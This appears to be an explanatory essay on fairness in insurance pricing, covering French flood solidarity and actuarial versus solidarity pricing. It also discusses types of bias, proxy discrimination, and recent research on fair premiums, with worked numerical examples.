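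In 2022, Charpentier and two co-authors examined what would happen if flood premiums followed risk, comparing several models of flood risk based only on a home's location. They point out that chance alone can produce a concentration of losses very similar to the one observed over 20 years, when about 15% of households suffered about 90% of the losses. If every household had the same 1% risk of a flood each year, independently of the others, the probability of escaping for 20 years would be 0.99 to the power of 20, or 81.8%. The remaining 18.2% of households would account for all of the losses, although all households faced the same risk. Flood risk does vary by location, but the calculation shows that a list of past victims cannot establish by how much.

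Their findings on wealth are more awkward for defenders of the flat rate. They looked at home prices in towns with official flood-prevention plans, covering coastal flooding in Vendée and Loire-Atlantique and river flooding in the Var. Some wealthier areas that people had not regarded as dangerous are now exposed to flooding from the sea, so well-off owners could become the main beneficiaries of a scheme seen as protecting the worst-off. In an invented example with a 20% surcharge, the owner of a flat with no flood risk and an ordinary premium of 250 pays an extra 50, while the owner of a seaside villa with a premium of 1,000 pays an extra 200. If the villa's expected flood losses are 800 a year, its owner receives a subsidy of 600, partly from people in flats.

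The three accepted that some segmentation may become desirable, and tested premiums that mix different levels of solidarity. One weight set the national share, with main values of 0, 20 and 40%, and a second divided the remainder between wider and more local sharing. They found no general pattern, and a simplified example with made-up figures shows why. Suppose the average flood cost is 40 in the country, 100 in a region and 20 in one safe town within it. If the premium is 40% national, 54% regional and 6% local, the town pays about 71. If the national share falls to 20% and the rest is divided in the same proportions, it pays about 82. The town pays more, although it is safer than the country as a whole, because it now shares more of its high-risk region's costs. Cutting the national share would lower its premium only if the tariff also gave much more weight to the town's own risk.

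Climate change also threatens pooling, because the losses from one storm or flood are not independent. Niakh, Charpentier and colleagues (2025) note in *Disaster Risk Financing through Taxation* that 36 American insurers became insolvent because of natural disasters between 1969 and 1998. Their model combines an insurer with a government that provides money when the insurer runs out.

Suppose two regions pay premiums of 60 in total and the insurer adds 40 of its own capital. If losses are 50, the insurer pays them and shares out the surplus 10. If they are 80, it pays in full and nobody receives a surplus. If they are 150, with 90 in one region and 60 in the other, the insurer pays out all 100 in proportion to the losses, so the regions receive 60 and 40. The government raises the missing 50 through taxes, taking account of each region's wealth as well as its exposure to disasters. Niakh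 and colleagues look for a tax rule that every region would accept and that cannot be changed to help one region without hurting another.

In the model, a region's premium rises with its expected loss and the variability of that loss, and taxation provides solidarity when a disaster is too large for the insurer. The French scheme of 1982 instead builds solidarity into every household's annual premium. Charpentier's work thus supports neither a flat rate in every case nor leaving catastrophe cover to the market.

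A fixed rate also gives insurers a reason to avoid high-risk homes, and better data could make those homes easier to identify. An insurer that may not charge a riverside home more for flood cover, for example, can decline to insure it at all. Charpentier (2026), in *Qui doit partager le risque avec qui ?*, observes that a pricing rule can change who is in the group, for instance if it leads the insurer to refuse certain profiles. Such withdrawals seem limited in France so far. One proposal for keeping them limited is to vary the levy on insurers' surcharge income so that exposed areas become about as profitable as safe ones, while customers still pay the same rate.

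The worry has reached the general press. In August, Boursorama's *Régions "non assurables"* (2026) carried a call for collective cover of the areas that insurers have left, on the grounds that the market alone will produce more of them. Three months earlier, Barry and Charpentier had argued in the trade journal *L'Argus de l'assurance* that data and AI will not replace solidarity. This is easy to accept for floods, since a perfect map of the danger would show what cover for a riverside house should cost but would not make it more affordable.

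## Fairness: who should share risk with whom

Even with a perfect flood map, people could still disagree about who should pay to insure the riverside house. Barry and Charpentier take a historical approach to this question in a 2022 article, later published in *Ethics and Information Technology* as *Melting contestation* (2023). They argue that ideas of a fair premium have changed with what insurers could know about people and what the public would accept.

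### From a shared fate to one's own risk

At the height of the industrial era, insurers knew little about which individuals were likely to have an accident. People thought misfortune could strike anyone, which justified very broad cover at a shared cost. Conservative critics objected that this cover encouraged bad behaviour.

During the 20th century, insurers gathered more data, and fairness came to mean equal treatment within a class. As early as 1909, the Kansas insurance regulator defined a rate as fair if it treated similar people in the same way. On this view, a 22-year-old driver can complain about paying more than another 22-year-old with the same car and record, but not about paying more than a 50-year-old. Actuaries began to imagine a perfect rate, set for a class of identical risks. By that standard, a cross-subsidy between members of a class, which an earlier generation might have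 called solidarity, was a pricing error.

More recently, fairness has come to mean that each person pays for his or her own risk. Courts helped bring this about. In *Norris*, a 1983 American case about retirement benefits, the judge held that even a true generalisation about women could not justify paying an individual woman less each month. Applied consistently, this argument would rule out every rating class, because a class price always applies to one person what the insurer has learned from others. Data on behaviour seemed to offer a way to price individuals without relying on classes, but insurers' practice has changed much less than the ideal. The older ideas of fairness also survive, for example in the French flood scheme.

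### Three types of bias

Barry and Charpentier sort the historical complaints about insurance prices into three types of bias.

In type 1, the classes misstate the risk, through error or prejudice. American underwriting manuals of the 1970s, for example, described women as unreliable, unstable in their work and incapable of making financial decisions. These stereotypes helped justify treating men and women differently.

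In type 2, the correlation is real but the variable is not the cause. In American lawsuits over motor insurance in the 1980s, the plaintiffs argued that women had cheaper claims because they drove less, so sex predicted claims only as a proxy for mileage.

In type 3, people accept that the variable is a cause of risk but still refuse to let insurers use it to set prices. A gene may raise someone's expected medical costs, but most countries forbid health insurers to use genetic data. Nobody chooses their genes, and charging for them would create a disadvantage that did not exist before.

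The type of a bias depends on which causal explanation people believe. Life insurers did not use smoking in their mortality tables until the 1980s, partly because the statistician Ronald Fisher had argued that a gene might cause both lung cancer and the inclination to smoke. If Fisher had been right, a surcharge for smokers would have been a type 2 bias, and a surcharge for the gene itself a type 3 bias. If smoking causes cancer and people choose to smoke, a surcharge for smokers is neither type of bias.

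American insurers' use of credit scores caused a similar dispute. Insurers said a good score reflected careful behaviour. Their critics showed that scores predicted whether people would claim after an accident, but not whether they would have one. A driver who is short of money may claim for a dent that a richer driver would pay to repair. Those claims cost the insurer money, so the score is a valid predictor, but policymakers were reluctant to let insurers charge people more for being poor.

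Barry and Charpentier doubt that machine learning removes the first two types, even though an algorithm can select variables without an actuary's preconceptions. In one medical example from the 1990s, a neural network classified pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did well in the data because hospitals knew they were in danger and treated them quickly. The model fitted its data extremely well, but using it to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients who needed urgent care.

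### What a ban on one variable can achieve

Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of men and women. Low-mileage drivers have an expected loss of 60 and high-mileage drivers 140, whatever their sex. Low-mileage drivers make up 75% of the women and 25% of the men. The table compares four ways of setting premiums.

| Tariff | Low-mileage woman | High-mileage woman | Low-mileage man | High-mileage man | Average for women | Average for men |
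|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mileage only | 60 | 140 | 60 | 140 | 80 | 120 |
| Sex only | 80 | 80 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| Mileage, with averages equalised | 80 | 160 | 40 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| One price | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers may not use sex to set prices. That makes the sex-only tariff illegal, which helps the low-mileage man who was paying 120 against an expected loss of 60. The mileage-only tariff is legal, but men still pay 40 more than women on average. To close that gap while still charging by mileage, the insurer has to add 20 to every woman's premium and take 20 off every man's. A low-mileage woman then pays 80 and a low-mileage man pays 40. This tariff is also illegal because it sets prices by sex.

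Barry and Charpentier conclude that an insurer can never both keep the average price equal for men and women and charge the same price to two people who differ only in sex. The single price of 100 is an exception, but it ignores mileage. If low-mileage drivers pay L and high-mileage drivers pay H, women pay 0.75L + 0.25H on average and men pay 0.25L + 0.75H. These averages differ by half of H − L, so they are equal only when mileage doesn't affect the price. The conflict therefore arises whenever an insurer wants to use a rating factor that is distributed unequally between the groups.

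The legal opinion in the European case compared sex to race and ethnic origin because the insured person has no influence over any of them. It pointed instead to individual habits, such as diet, work and leisure. Barry and Charpentier connect this with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck, which follows from a person's choices, and brute luck, which does not. The distinction is hard to apply to mileage, for example, because some people drive a long way for pleasure and others because they can't afford to live near their work.

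### Three pillars, then a trilemma

Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025), in *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates*, turned these disputes into things an actuary can measure. Olivier Côté and Marie-Pier Côté work at Université Laval in Quebec. They and Charpentier distinguish three dimensions of fairness:

- Actuarial fairness requires premiums to match expected losses. Each group should pay for its own claims, so loss ratios should be equal across groups.
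- Solidarity requires premiums to be similar across protected groups, even if their risks differ. The weak version asks for equal averages and the strong version for identical distributions.
- Causality requires each rating factor to affect the price only as much as it truly affects the risk. It should not also carry information about a protected attribute.

Solidarity has a narrower meaning here than in the 2015 argument, where it covered every difference in risk that the tariff ignored. An insurer can now achieve it by equalising average premiums between groups, while still charging very different premiums within each group. Equal averages also don't guarantee that the subsidy goes to people who need it. In the mileage example, women subsidise men regardless of which group is poorer.

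Suppose drivers with low credit scores cost 150 a year and other drivers 100, wherever they live. A city has two halves of equal size, and 70% of drivers in the north but only 10% in the south have low scores. An insurer that deletes the credit score and keeps the address will charge 135 in the north and 105 in the south, although address has no causal effect on claims. A northern driver with a good score pays 35 more than their expected loss. If the actuary instead estimates the effect of address by comparing drivers with the same score, that effect is zero, and everybody pays the city average of 120. Côté and colleagues use the term "proxy vulnerability" for the difference of 15 between this premium and the one based on address.

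They measured it on about 768,000 vehicles that one insurer covered in Quebec in 2016 and 2017, with a low credit score as the sensitive attribute. If the rules only required the insurer to omit the score, most customers might get a modest rebate, but a vulnerable minority could pay 15 to 30% too much. On a premium equal to the average annual claim cost, about $190, that is roughly $29 to $57. The result comes from one company, one type of cover and one attribute, but it shows that deleting a variable can harm some of the people it should protect. The remedy also has a drawback, since an insurer has to collect the sensitive information to remove its influence.

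Côté and colleagues place five possible premiums on a spectrum. The "best-estimate" premium uses everything, including the sensitive attribute. The "unaware" premium leaves the attribute out, and the "aware" premium controls for it, as in the comparison of drivers with the same score. In the mileage example, all three are 60 for low mileage and 140 for high mileage, because sex adds no information once the insurer knows the mileage. The "corrective" premium makes the groups' premiums similar. If only the averages have to be equal, it is the equalised tariff in the table. The "hyperaware" premium is as close to the corrective one as possible without charging men and women differently for the same mileage. It would be 70 for low mileage and 130 for high mileage. Women would pay 85 on average and men 115, which reduces the gap from 40 to 30.

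The same three researchers described the dimensions as pillars of governance in a working paper. Institut Louis Bachelier's *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* (2025) summarises that paper. Each pillar has a drawback. Actuarial fairness may reinforce social and economic disparities, solidarity may make the market less efficient, and causality depends on assumptions that cannot always be verified. The researchers hold that none of the three should dominate.

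The SCOR Foundation lists a September 2026 paper by Charpentier titled *Governing Fairness in Insurance Pricing: The Trilemma of Actuarial Adequacy, Solidarity, and Causal Legitimacy*. "Trilemma" normally implies that the three goals cannot all be fully met at once, which his earlier term "pillars" did not. The mileage example fits "trilemma" better. Charging 60 and 140 satisfies actuarial fairness and causality but leaves the averages 40 apart, and every tariff that closes the gap makes some people's premiums differ from their risk.

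Measurement does not determine which demand should give way. Côté and colleagues take the protected attribute as given, and it varies by place: gender in Europe, race in Texas, religion in California, credit score in Ontario. They hold that every complaint about fairness comes down to a breach of one dimension or a trade-off between dimensions. That seems too strong, because whether credit scores should be protected is itself a dispute about fairness. Legislatures and courts have usually settled such disputes.

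Côté and colleagues expect insurers to neglect solidarity and causality without outside pressure, such as regulation, because a company that adopts them alone may lose low-risk customers to its rivals. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Designing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, regulators are moving from banning particular inputs to asking insurers to show that their models do not produce unfair outcomes. Barry and Charpentier add that a transparent price table may still be unfair, but customers can see what it charges for and challenge it, which is much harder with an opaque algorithm.

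### A test, a scale and a duality

Michel Denuit, Charpentier's co-author in 2015, has developed a criterion that stays closer to actuarial fairness. *Balance and fairness through multicalibration in nonlife insurance pricing* (Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin, 2026) starts from autocalibration, which means that people who pay similar premiums have average claims equal to those premiums. Multicalibration requires this to hold within each protected group. For example, among customers paying 60, women's claims should average 60, and so should men's.

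The mileage-only tariff passes this test, although men pay 40 more than women on average. The single price of 100 fails it because women's claims average 80 and men's average 120. A regulator who wants men and women to pay the same on average would prefer the single price. Multicalibration is useful for detecting hidden subsidies between groups, but not for deciding whether they are justified.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, place actuarial fairness and solidarity at the ends of a continuum. Decision-makers choose the parameter α, which sets the position between them, and the method guarantees that the insurer stays solvent. Suppose risk-based premiums are 60 for low-mileage drivers and 140 for high-mileage drivers, and a single price would be 100. Under a simple blend, which may differ from their formula, the two groups would pay 80 and 120 at the halfway point.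 Setting α makes the political choice explicit, which is an advantage. But the scale has no obvious place for causality, because two tariffs can involve the same amount of subsidy while one prices mileage and the other uses sex as a proxy for it.

In *That's not Fair! Navigating the Duality of Fairness in Insurance*, Chalkias, Jarzabkowski and colleagues (2026) object to treating the two principles as a trade-off and prefer to call them a duality. They also separate risk-reflective modelling from any single definition of fairness. Their evidence comes from a pool that a government created by law to keep insurance affordable in high-risk areas, which the University of Sheffield says they studied for four years. A pool with that legal duty is a favourable place to find the two principles coexisting, and a company facing competitors might have less room to combine them.

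The two descriptions conflict less than they appear to. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) divide tariff construction into steps. The insurer starts with a price for each person's risk, sorts people into classes, averages the prices within each class, and may then transfer money between classes. It can therefore estimate the two risks, 60 and 140, as accurately as possible, then transfer 20 from each low-mileage driver to each high-mileage driver. The insurer has then followed both principles, as Chalkias and colleagues suggest. The resulting premiums of 80 and 120 are also halfway along the continuum. For any one customer, each further unit of subsidy still moves the premium further from the risk.

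Hansen and colleagues also proved that, when there are finitely many levels of risk, an insurer that charges everyone exactly their risk price must have at least a certain difference in the make-up of its tariff classes. In the mileage example, the cheap class is 75% women and the expensive class is 25% women. The insurer can remove that difference by merging the classes, but then everyone's premium differs from their expected loss by 40.

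### The egalitarian case against solidarity pricing

Most objections to solidarity pricing concern efficiency, but the hardest to answer concerns equality. *Premium Justice*, an article in the *University of Chicago Business Law Review*, proposes looking at what people gain from insurance as well as what they pay. It measures this gain by consumer surplus, the difference between what the cover is worth to someone and its price. On this measure, risk-based pricing spreads the benefits more equally between low and high risks than solidarity pricing does.

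Suppose everyone values cover at 50 more than their expected loss, so that it is worth 110 to a low-risk person and 190 to a high-risk person. At a single price of 100, the low-risk person gains 10 and the high-risk person gains 90. If each instead pays their expected loss, 60 or 140, each gains 50. Someone who wants insurance to benefit everyone equally should apparently prefer the risk-based tariff.

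The reply is that the comparison should start before either person buys insurance, when the high risk already faces 80 more in expected losses. Risk-based premiums give both people the same gain and so leave the high risk 80 worse off, whereas the single price removes the difference. If the extra risk comes from a gene, equal gains from the contract do little to make up for it. High risks who cannot afford the premium of 140 gain nothing, and Barry and Charpentier warn that finer pricing could exclude such people from insurance.

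This reply is persuasive when risk comes from brute luck, but much weaker when it comes from choices. A driver who covers long distances for fun has no obvious claim to help from neighbours who take the bus, and neither does the wealthy owner of a seaside villa. Even when people at high risk deserve help, other policyholders may not be the right people to provide it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) holds that private insurance usually shares only bad luck among people with similar risks, and leaves subsidies out of its moral argument. A government could support people at high risk through taxes instead, although that support would then depend on each year's budget.

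### Who belongs to the group

All these proposals concern the price people inside a group should pay. In his September 2026 essay for *La Vie des idées*, Charpentier argues that the debate about the "just price" can hide an earlier question, which is who belongs to the group at all. The month before, he had posted the manuscript of a book, *Risk-Priced Society: Insurance, Algorithms, and Climate in the Age of Prediction*, for open review online in English and French.

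The essay discusses the mutual aid societies that preceded much of modern insurance. In 18th-century Paris, societies of journeymen collected regular contributions that entitled members to help in sickness or old age, so they no longer depended on a benefactor's goodwill. But these societies were often local and tied to one trade, and their rules could be moralising or exclusionary. Modern policyholders, by contrast, pay for the losses of people they don't know and to whom they owe nothing personally.

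Barry and Charpentier describe an older pricing rule that, like the flat flood rate, gave insurers a reason to turn people away. In 1884 Massachusetts prohibited life insurers from charging black and white customers different premiums, but insurers could still refuse to cover people. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, supported by the insurer Prudential, published a book to demonstrate that black Americans had higher mortality. He argued that equal premiums would be statistically unfair, and that insurers could therefore comply with the law only by refusing to insure black people.

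An insurer's own customers are an incomplete sample for judging fairness. Olivier Côté, Marie-Pier Côté and Charpentier made this point in *Selection bias in insurance: why portfolio-specific fairness fails to extend market-wide* (2024), and returned to the problem in July 2026 with a paper on recovering fair premiums for the whole market. Suppose insurer A charges every customer 80 and insurer B charges every customer 120. An auditor who examined either company alone would find that men and women pay the same. But if 75% of women and 25% of men are with A, women pay 90 on average across the market and men pay 110.

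A correction that works for one population can also fail for another. Adding 20 to women's premiums and taking 20 off men's leaves total premiums unchanged if there are equal numbers of each. If 60% of an insurer's customers are men, the same correction loses the insurer an average of 4 per policy. Hansen and colleagues therefore let the insurer's finances depend on its current portfolio, while a regulator may judge fairness on the wider population to whom the tariff will apply. The regulator then needs data from every insurer in the market, and some information about the people they all turned away.
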